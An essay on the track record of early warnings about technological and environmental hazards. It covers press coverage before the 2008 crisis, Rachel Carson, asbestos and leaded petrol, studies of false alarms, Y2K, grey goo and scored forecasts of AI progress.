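In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal documents from Facebook, which owned Instagram. Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied them before she left the company. On a 2019 slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

Officials had not seen this research. In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the company's findings on children, and Facebook did not hand them over.

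The documents were genuine, but weaker evidence of harm than the slide suggested. Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image, and that on most other problems more girls thought Instagram helped than hurt. All these figures came from users' own opinions about what had caused their feelings, and researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. The *Journal* was not early either, since in 2017 a British public health charity had ranked Instagram the worst of five platforms for young people's mental health. The newspaper added proof that the company had studied the problem and kept the results to itself. Reporters have since uncovered some of the harms of AI in a similar way.

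One good investigation doesn't show how many other harms reporters missed, and the best attempt to find out concerns finance, not technology. *Power Problem* (2009), by Dean Starkman of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, examined whether nine influential business news outlets had warned the public about mortgage lenders and Wall Street before the 2008 financial crisis. His team searched a news database for stories published from January 2000 to June 2007, pairing the names of banks and lenders with terms such as "predatory lending". They also asked the outlets to submit their best work. *The Backstory* (Vora, 2009) reports that Starkman and two colleagues read 2,000 stories. The list they published had 730 entries.

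The toughest investigations appeared between 2000 and 2003. In March 2000, for example, *The New York Times* linked the investment bank Lehman Brothers to a lender whose sales manual explained how to make a customer "lower his guard". From 2004 to 2006 the outlets mostly warned readers about risky mortgages and a possible housing bubble, and seldom investigated the firms behind the loans. Meanwhile subprime lending (lending to people with poor credit) grew from $200 billion in 2002 to $600 billion in 2006, or from about 7% of all mortgages to 20%.

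The *Los Angeles Times* was an exception. In February 2005 it used court documents and interviews with former employees to expose the sales methods of Ameriquest, then one of the country's largest lenders. The stories helped prompt an investigation by several states, and Ameriquest agreed to a $325 million settlement the next year.

Many editors insisted that they had warned the public and nobody had listened. Their claim is defensible if simply reporting that a harm may be coming counts as an early warning. *Fortune* asked whether the housing boom was over in September 2004, about two years before house prices peaked and four years before Lehman collapsed. Starkman wanted stories that confronted powerful firms about their basic business while they were still powerful. The outlets failed by that standard, but another grader could reasonably rate the same coverage higher. Columbia Magazine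 noted that contributors to *Bad News*, a later book on the subject, disagreed about whether the business press had missed the story.

Starkman started from a known disaster, so his study doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false alarms. The first warning of the bubble appeared in the autumn of 2001 and prices kept rising until 2006, so some of the warnings may have looked like false alarms for years.

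### Carrying scientists' warnings to the public

In June 1962 *The New Yorker* published three articles by the marine biologist Rachel Carson on the damage that DDT and other pesticides were doing to wildlife. Government scientists already knew about much of it. Carson's former employer, the US Fish and Wildlife Service, had reported in the 1940s that DDT could kill birds and fish. The Agriculture Department still began a campaign in 1957 to wipe out fire ants across the South with chemicals more poisonous than DDT, and biologists soon found dead birds in the treated areas.

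Carson gathered these scattered findings and explained them to general readers. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in 1963, and the United States banned almost all uses of DDT in 1972. Her warning about birds proved right. In 1967 a British biologist reported that the eggshells of birds of prey had become thinner since the 1940s, and other researchers traced the thinning to DDT. The number of bald eagle pairs in the United States outside Alaska rose from about 400 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2007.

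Carson's warnings about human health have held up less well. In *Silent Spring*, the book that followed the articles, she devoted a chapter to pesticides and cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as "probably carcinogenic" only in 2015, and it considered the evidence from studies of people limited. Carson was most accurate where scientists had already documented deaths, as one would expect of a writer who relied on their work.

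The new coronavirus was a harder test, because in early 2020 even experts did not know how bad it would be. On 30 January the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the immediate risk to the American public was low. Two days later *The Washington Post* ran a headline calling flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". BuzzFeed News had already told its readers to worry about flu instead. Vox, another news site, said on Twitter that the outbreak would not become a deadly pandemic, and deleted the message in March.

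The *Post*'s headline was true that day. Flu had killed about 10,000 Americans that winter and the coronavirus had killed none. But deaths so far are a poor guide to the danger of a fast-spreading disease to which nobody is immune. The 1918 flu pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. Even a 5% chance of a repeat would have meant about 34,000 deaths on average, roughly as many as flu causes in a typical year. A reporter could have seen that the comparison with flu was misleading without believing that a pandemic was likely.

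Other reporters did better with much the same information. On 2 February *The New York Times* reported that experts increasingly expected a pandemic. It quoted Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, who thought a pandemic was almost certain but did not know whether it would be catastrophic. On 24 February *The Atlantic* published a forecast by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch that 40 to 70% of the world's people would catch the virus within a year. Fewer did, partly because governments closed schools and businesses to slow the spread. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimates that about 44% had caught it by November 2021.

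These few stories suggest that the question reporters asked mattered. Those who asked about the present danger got a reassuring answer, while those who asked epidemiologists what might happen next warned readers roughly five weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The stories are too few to show what proportion of the early coverage was misleading.

### Predicting new dangers

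In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could destroy humanity, because their products might copy themselves and spread out of control. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. That July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz".

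Joy committed himself to several dates, which makes the essay easier to grade than most writing of its kind.

| Claim in 2000 | Due | Position in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics, with single molecules as circuit parts, will mature and make a great deal of money | 2010 | Still a laboratory subject; chips are still made of silicon | Wrong |
| A breakthrough is "quite likely" that would allow assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule | 2020 | No such breakthrough | Wrong |
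| Computers a million times as powerful as a PC of 2000 will exist in quantity | 2030 | The best AI chips come close, for the rough arithmetic that AI uses | On course |
| Intelligent robots will be possible, and soon afterwards robots that make improved copies of themselves | 2030 | AI programs do much expert work; no robot can build another unaided | Open |
| Small groups will be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone | None | Small teams have built viruses from purchased DNA; no known attack | Open |
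| Self-copying computer programs can at worst disable a machine or a network | None | A computer worm wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran by 2010 | Wrong |

Both of Joy's forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong. He had earlier stopped worrying about nanotechnology because physicists told him that it might not work, at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that molecular electronics had become practical. The two failed forecasts relied heavily on Hasslacher's opinion. So did Joy's expectation about computing power, which is coming true mainly because engineers kept improving silicon chips. Governments never adopted the restrictions Joy proposed, so those restrictions can't explain why the world has avoided runaway nanotechnology.

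The last row of the table is the most surprising, because computer networks were Joy's own field. He contrasted them with newer technologies to show how much more dangerous those would be in the physical world. Stuxnet, the worm in Iran, copied itself from machine to machine and damaged equipment, the combination he had ruled out.

Joy's most important warnings, about robots and engineered disease, remain unresolved. He gave no probability for either. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that humanity had "a better than even chance" of coming through. The essay gave no dates for these estimates, so critics could not have scored them either.

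Joy is only one essayist, but researchers have scored the kind of experts who write opinion pieces and appear on television. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* summarises a twenty-year project that collected thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts, mostly about politics and economics. Experts who specialised in good news gave their ten-year forecasts a 65% chance, and 15% came true. Those who specialised in bad news gave theirs 70%, and 12% came true. If all the bad-news forecasts had been given at 70%, their Brier score would have been 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

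Journalists, historians and economists were almost equally accurate, as Marquette University Law School recounts, but famous experts did worse than unknown ones. Tetlock attributes this to the media's preference for "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea and sound sure of themselves, over "foxes", who draw on many ideas and keep adding qualifications. In *Expert political judgment*, Tetlock (2006) found that experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident and received less media attention. The correlation with media attention was 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so many careful experts still appear on television. He also thinks the influence runs both ways, since overconfident people may seek attention as well as attract it.

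The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that the project made experts look worse than they are by concentrating on hard and controversial questions. This is a fair criticism of the claim that experts know little, but it matters less for the comparison between famous and obscure experts, because both groups faced hard questions.

Hedgehogs are less accurate on average, but in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock agrees that they would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years. Newspapers that look for people who foresaw a disaster, as they did after the 2008 crisis, will therefore tend to find hedgehogs.

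### Officials, journalists and campaigners on war

Only one research project seems to have compared journalists directly with other sources of warning, and its subject was armed conflict. Christoph Meyer of King's College London and his colleagues studied how Western governments and international bodies received warnings about places such as Rwanda, Darfur and Georgia. To examine journalism, they surveyed analysts, interviewed correspondents, editors, officials and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and analysed how newspapers from four countries covered eight crises (*Outside-In Warnings*, 2019).

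A warning's source mattered more than its content. Senior officials had the most influence if they had recently been in the country and the recipients saw them as part of their own group, according to King's College London's *More About Foresight*. Next came articles in quality newspapers by journalists with an established record on the country or issue. NGOs such as the International Crisis Group had less influence than those journalists. King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union* reports that both the journalists and the NGOs had considerably more impact than intelligence analysts' watch-lists and other formal warnings.

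Press warnings often came far too late, however, and in hedged language, because journalists wanted to remain objective reporters. Yet De Franco, one of Meyer's co-authors, suggests in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* that journalists and NGO staff may have stronger reasons than officials to raise the alarm early in a crisis, and less fear for their reputations. Newspapers have also closed many of their foreign bureaus, and Hamilton describes young freelancers taking over some of the work of experienced correspondents, the journalists officials were most likely to trust.

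This ranking measures influence, not accuracy. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) sets out to explain when warnings persuade foreign policymakers, and a persuasive warning can be wrong. A government therefore cannot use the ranking to decide whom to believe, but the ranking helps explain why a sound warning from an intelligence analyst might get less attention than a newspaper article.

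The sources also influence one another. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the media and NGOs affect the warnings officials give inside government. If a newspaper and an intelligence agency warn of the same danger, one may have got the idea from the other, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than two independent discoveries.

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) found that most of the sources cited as early warnings of the 1994 Rwandan genocide contained no warning. Many writers had used these sources to argue that governments received ample notice and chose to ignore it. Some of the sources described worrying signs without stating what might follow. Historians of technology could easily make the same mistake by counting every uneasy article about a new invention as a prediction of what went wrong.

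### Why nobody has scored the coverage of technology

No published study appears to have graded news coverage of technology risks against what later happened. One obstacle is the amount of coverage. *The Wall Street Journal* alone published 220,000 stories in the seven and a half years that Starkman examined. Even if all 730 entries on his list had come from that newspaper, they would have been about one in 300 of its stories.

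It is also unclear what to grade, because a newspaper may print an alarming article and a soothing one in the same week. If one alarming article is enough for a hit, the press as a whole will appear to foresee almost everything. Suppose that nine newspapers each independently warn about a random 30% of technologies. The chance that at least one of them warns about any given technology is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. Together they would have a hit rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 96%, so their warnings would not help readers tell a dangerous technology from a safe one.

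Starkman gave a similar reason in 2008 for distrusting collections of prescient articles. Talking Biz News' *Assessing the performance of business journalism isn't that simple* (2008) reports his argument that a fair test has to consider everything else the same outlets were writing about the banks. The test would also have to account for how prominently articles ran. *The Wall Street Journal* repeatedly criticised risky mortgages in 2004 and 2005, but usually on the front of an inside section rather than the front page.

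Graders also have to decide whether a newspaper has issued a warning when its reporter quotes one scientist who is worried and another who is not. They could record what an ordinary reader would conclude, as Lehner and colleagues did with intelligence reports. They would need to choose the technologies before looking at the coverage. The 102 candidates that SRI Consulting considered for the National Intelligence Council in 2008 would be a convenient list, because most never became famous for either success or harm.

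### What decides which dangers get reported

News organisations compete for attention, which favours dramatic events over gradual harm. *Media Reporting on International Affairs* (Shaver, Dantas and colleagues, 2021) found that the amount of American reporting on an international issue tracked its human toll only modestly. Research reviewed in *Unreported Realities* shows that more violent events are more likely to receive coverage. When a pesticide slowly thins eggshells, there is no obvious day on which to report it. Carson got round this by writing at length for a magazine that did not need a news event.

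Competition for readers does not always lead to exaggeration. The year-2000 computer bug had a fixed date and a simple story, and it received enormous coverage. But in early February 2020, a reassuring headline about flu could also attract readers, because many anxious people wanted to hear that they need not worry.

Reporters also depend on their sources. Official statements are safe to print, and a journalist with no training in epidemiology may hesitate to look beyond one saying that the immediate risk from the coronavirus is low. Before the financial crisis, according to ProMarket, reporters' sources were mostly industry insiders who assured them that everything was fine. The problem is worse with new technologies, because the people who understand them best often work for the companies that sell them.

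Starkman thinks business reporters were cautious because they didn't want to offend the banks they relied on for stories. He gives even more weight to the retreat of federal regulators after 2003. Investigations and lawsuits produce documents that reporters can use, so when regulators stop investigating, journalists lose evidence just as their own work becomes more important.

Some reporters managed without access. Mike Hudson investigated Citigroup's subprime business as a freelance in 2003 while working full time for *The Roanoke Times*, a regional newspaper in Virginia. In 2005 he was one of the two reporters on the Ameriquest story. In June 2007, by then at *The Wall Street Journal*, he used lawsuits and interviews with 25 former employees to describe how Lehman's own lending companies had falsified borrowers' documents. Some of the records he used had been available for years.

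## How many early warnings were false alarms, and how many true ones were ignored?

Some of the evidence against mortgage lenders was available years before reporters used it, and delays in acting on industrial hazards have been much longer. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999. Other warnings were wrong. In the best sample available, 18 of 31 public alarms about technology proved true and 13 proved false.

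### Two collections of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency, which supplies the EU with environmental information, has published two volumes of case histories. In the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists wrote about fourteen hazards, including asbestos, X-rays, overfishing and "mad cow disease". The editors chose well-known hazards that scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what harm or expense resulted from their action or inaction, and what lessons followed.

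The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and other old cases. It also covered technologies whose dangers were still disputed, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops. The agency concluded that the evidence in the nine historical health cases had been more than enough to act much earlier, and that companies had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

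The choice of cases made that conclusion almost inevitable. The editors were looking for hazards that had done harm, so they were unlikely to include a warning that proved false or one that a government heeded at once. Many authors had also taken part in the events they described, as the agency acknowledged. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had spent years trying to reduce workers' exposure to it. They knew their subjects in detail, but they may have found the early evidence more convincing than a neutral reader would have at the time.

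The agency calls these cases "false negatives", meaning that governments wrongly treated a hazard as harmless. The people who gave the warnings were right, so their warnings count as correct predictions even though regulators failed to act on them.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, wrote in 1898 that a microscope had revealed the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of asbestos particles, and that breathing them had injured workers. Her report appeared in an annual volume that circulated widely among policymakers, who ignored it. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said that ten people had worked in the same room and he was the only survivor. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry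 left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

The first strong evidence came in 1930, 32 years after Deane's report, when two government inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, published a study of 363 asbestos workers. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, affected 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and none of those employed for less than four. The true rate was probably higher, because the inspectors examined only current workers and missed anyone who had left because of illness. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and officials had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

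Doctors began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk. Five years later, researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found that all but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some while playing on waste dumps as children. Britain tightened its rules in 1969 and again in the 1980s, but did not ban asbestos fully until 1999, 44 years after Doll's study.

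By 2001 asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the European Environment Agency expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have about 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 people.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 a chemist at the US Public Health Service had called the plan a serious menace to public health. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how the industry ignored such warnings and paid for research by scientists willing to support it.

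In October 1924 about two dozen workers at a New Jersey refinery developed severe lead poisoning, and five died. New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, and in 1925 manufacturers stopped production for over nine months. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on poison gas, warned that an estimated 30 tons of lead a year would settle as dust on Fifth Avenue. Many experts repeated the warning at a one-day government hearing that year, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

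A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers and garage workers. It reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but cautioned that wider use might bring different results and asked for more research. For decades almost all of that research came from the industry. The refinery poisonings had shown that concentrated lead could kill, but nobody had yet measured what small amounts did to the public over many years.

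That evidence came in the 1960s and 1970s. Independent scientists, including the geochemist Clair Patterson, showed that people had hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than people did before the industrial revolution. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States had begun to reduce lead in petrol by then, and according to *Lead in petrol* (1990), the amount of lead in Americans' blood fell closely in line with the use of leaded petrol. The country banned leaded petrol completely for road vehicles in 1996, 74 years after the first warning. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), Needleman contrasts the two years it took to put lead into petrol with the 60 it took to reverse the decision.

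### Who warned first?

The table gives an early warning, usually the first, for eleven hazards that the two volumes cover.

| Hazard | Year | Who gave the warning |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1896 | Inventors and doctors who had seen or suffered burns |
| Benzene | 1897 | A Swedish medical scientist, after women making bicycle tyres fell ill |
| Asbestos | 1898 | A factory inspector |
| PCBs, used in electrical equipment | 1899 | A German doctor, who saw skin disease in workers handling related chemicals |
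| Leaded petrol | 1922 | A government chemist |
| DES, a hormone given to pregnant women | 1938 | Academic scientists, who found cancers in mice |
| DDT | 1940s | Government biologists |
| Mercury at Minamata | 1956 | Doctors at the polluting company's own hospital |
| DBCP, a pesticide that made men infertile | 1961 | Scientists working for the manufacturers |
| Vinyl chloride, as a cause of cancer | 1970 | A company doctor, from experiments on rats |
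| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1974 | Academic chemists |

No journalist appears in the table, but the agency asked for the first credible *scientific* warning, which favours scientists and doctors. Murray's patient had noticed that his workmates were dying before any doctor took an interest.

In three of the eleven cases, the early warning came from people who worked for the companies responsible. Chisso, the chemical company at Minamata, later hindered outside research into the disease. Requiring companies to publish their own safety findings might therefore make some warnings public years earlier.

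### Four false alarms out of 88

The first volume contained no false alarms. The agency had invited industry representatives to submit cases in which a precaution proved unnecessary. They pointed to the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which lists about 25. When the editors asked for the strongest half-dozen, nobody was willing to submit them.

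Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, collects 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. It counts a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities suspected a risk and took measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

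| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was disputed or incomplete | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

US regulators required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did not do so in people. Regulators also held back the irradiation of food, which kills germs, long after tests suggested it was safe for consumers. The other two false positives did not involve a new technology. In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because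 it expected another severe outbreak of a crop disease.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their evidence is too weak for such a general claim, partly because they measured mistaken regulation rather than mistaken warnings. For example, the false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count as a false positive in this study because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

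How disputed cases are treated matters even more. Hansen and Tickner called an alarm false only if there was strong evidence of safety, which is hard to get. They note that the World Health Organization (WHO)'s cancer agency had classed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic". A false alarm could therefore remain "disputed" for decades. They classed mobile phones as disputed, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the WHO found no link between the phones and brain cancer.

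Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had published the same count six years earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that their criteria labelled some highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause or a deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

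The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. If only the four false positives and the 28 real risks are counted, 12.5% of the alarms were false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false as well, the share would be 35%. That would be slightly too high, since one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every disputed alarm also proved false, the share would be 63%.

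None of these percentages applies to warnings in general, because most of the 88 cases came from books and articles complaining about over-regulation. False alarms should be more common in such a collection than elsewhere, yet at least some of the critics' examples, including ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, were plainly real hazards.

### A fairer sample

In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team identified more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology had worried the public, and they studied 45 in detail. They collected these cases before anyone knew how most of them would end. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, later took 31 health warnings from the collection, dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged them with about thirty years of further evidence. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, reports that 18 of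 the warnings (58%) were true and 13 were false.

In Mazur's study of warnings that reached the press, those from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. This is some of the best evidence that the source of a technology warning helps predict whether it is true, although Rachel Carson, whom Mazur counts as a citizen and not a research scientist, was right about wildlife.

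The sample is so small that, even if Lawless had chosen the cases at random, the true precision could plausibly lie between 41% and 74%. His team instead aimed for a representative selection without following a fixed rule, and left out most workplace dangers, such as asbestos in factories. The sample also contains only technologies that caused alarm, so it measures only precision.

To find the hit rate and the false alarm rate, researchers would have to start with technologies instead of warnings. They could draw a random sample of the chemicals and products that went on sale in the 1960s and search the journals, newspapers and official reports of the next ten years for warnings about each one. People who had not seen the warnings would then grade the harm. The sample would have to be large, because if 3% of the products had done serious harm, a sample of 300 would include only about nine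 harmful ones, too few for a reliable hit rate.

### The year-2000 bug

Even a perfect sample of warnings would include some that are hard to classify as true or false, such as those about the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and so would confuse 2000 with 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, and by the late 1990s some commentators expected power cuts, bank failures and food shortages. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem. On 1 January 2000 there were only scattered faults. EUISS counts the bug as a successful warning, while the European Environment Agency mentions it as a possible false alarm.

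The fault was real. By 1997 cash registers at a Michigan grocer were crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had found and repaired many similar errors, so the warning did prevent some harm.

But these repairs don't prove that neglect would have caused a disaster. Italy and Russia started late and spent comparatively little. The US State Department was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and three neighbouring countries before the new year, but nothing serious happened there. Many small American firms did nothing and also had little trouble. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

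The comparison is imperfect because Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, and countries that started late could use software that American companies had already corrected. Small firms could often fix a fault after it appeared, which a power company could not safely do. Still, if unrepaired systems had usually failed badly, at least some places that did little to prepare should have had serious problems.

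The most reasonable conclusion is that the Y2K warnings about programs getting dates wrong were true, but those about social breakdown were greatly exaggerated. Banks were right to check their systems, but most families did not need to stockpile food.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

Prevention can't explain why nanomachines never did the harm people warned of. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves from the materials around them. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days the machines would outweigh the earth. This danger became known as "grey goo", and Joy's essay brought it to a wider public in 2000.

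The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that someone can build the first machine and that the copies never run short of energy or raw materials. From 2001 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible, because the "fingers" needed to place individual atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler rejected that argument, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so a runaway replicator was unlikely to arise by accident.

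Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built the self-replicating assemblers it warned about. Researchers found no way to build them, rather than holding back out of caution as they briefly did with recombinant DNA. Most of the field worked on coatings, electronics and medicines.

As a warning about the forty years after 1986, grey goo was a false alarm. It also drew attention away from the more ordinary question of whether the tiny particles already used in consumer products might be toxic. Hansen and Tickner could not have counted the warning as a regulatory false positive, because no government restricted self-copying machines. No one has shown that such machines are impossible, and since bacteria already copy themselves, something similar might one day be built.

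### Why people ignored true warnings

Money was the most obvious reason warnings were ignored. Companies knew what regulation would cost them, and many of the people at risk did not know they were in danger. Turner Brothers, the British asbestos firm that owned the Rochdale factory, made almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. The firm's directors had tried to stop Doll from publishing his results. The European Environment Agency reports that beryllium producers in the United States hired public relations firms to dispute evidence that workers were developing lung disease at exposures the rules allowed.

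Companies deny false alarms as well as true ones, so a denial is weak evidence of whether a danger is real. Evidence that a company has hidden its own findings is much more informative.

Officials and scientists often asked for proof that nobody was collecting. British factory inspectors looked at asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act, but no one had tracked workers' health over time. The lead industry could say for decades that nobody had shown harm to the public, because it paid for nearly all the research. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. According to research that Hansen and Tickner cite, officials also had reason to wait because an agency that admits to a danger has to deal with it and may have to explain why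 it did not act sooner.

Long delays between exposure and disease made proof even harder. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos. By the time workers died, their factories had usually become less dusty, so managers could blame past conditions and claim that the current ones were safe. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years. Healthy survivors also made asbestos look safer than it was. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants pointed to the fit old men at the annual pensioners' party, overlooking the people the dust had killed.

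### When more false alarms are worth the cost

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the precaution is worthwhile on average when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a danger would cause a loss 20 times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the danger is above 5%. A government that acted on many warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, would respond to about 19 false alarms for every true one and still break even.

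In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a New Jersey base, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 to 3.5%. With a less effective vaccine, the chance would have had to be higher.

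The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Lawsuits and compensation raised the cost to roughly $220 million, which moves the threshold to between 3 and 6%, before counting the deaths and injuries. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Other officials feared that it would then reach people too late, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

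Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, argues that extra caution is justified when the harm would be severe or irreversible, when acting in time matters at least as much as being right, or when ignoring a true warning would be worse than heeding a false one. Leaded petrol met all these conditions. Experts in the 1920s already considered alcohol an equally effective and cleaner additive, so society would have lost little from a ban even if lead had proved harmless.

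False alarms can cause large losses, though. US regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for almost twenty years, and the Agriculture Department later estimated that its benefits would be more than double its costs. Some critics argue that the halt in building American nuclear plants made the country burn more fossil fuel, which pollutes the air. The formula should include such losses in C. It should also allow for lost trust, since people who have obeyed several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

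Governments often have options between a ban and doing nothing. In 1898 the British government could have required asbestos factories to install better ventilation and record which workers died and when. Deane had pointed out that only reliable death statistics would give convincing proof of harm. If anyone had collected them, Britain might have known well before 1930 whether asbestos was harming workers.

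## Who has predicted the pace of AI progress best?

Predictions about the pace of AI progress have been checked more thoroughly than other predictions about AI, because forecasters can compare them with new test results every few months. British factory inspectors had no such regular figures on asbestos workers' health. Most AI researchers and superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Forecasters who thought human-level AI might be only a few years away came closer, although some of them expected more progress in 2025 than occurred.

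Nearly all of these forecasts, like most of the older technology forecasts, are about what would become possible, so they don't yet show how well anyone foresees danger.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The 352 who replied, about a fifth of those she contacted, had all published at one of two leading conferences. For each milestone, some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years.

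Levermore (2023) scored the median answers to the first version after six and a half years. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner (0.29) or later (about 0.27).

That result is weaker than it sounds, because someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI actually reached, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. They were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. AI reached four of the eight milestones they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. Levermore also scored them a little harshly, because he rounded most forecasts down. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years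 and a 50% chance within ten, for example, he counted it as 10%.

The grades involved much judgement, and Levermore thought the number of milestones reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He did not think AI could yet write a high school essay that would earn high marks. Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and decided that AI had reached this milestone, in the year the researchers had predicted. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late.

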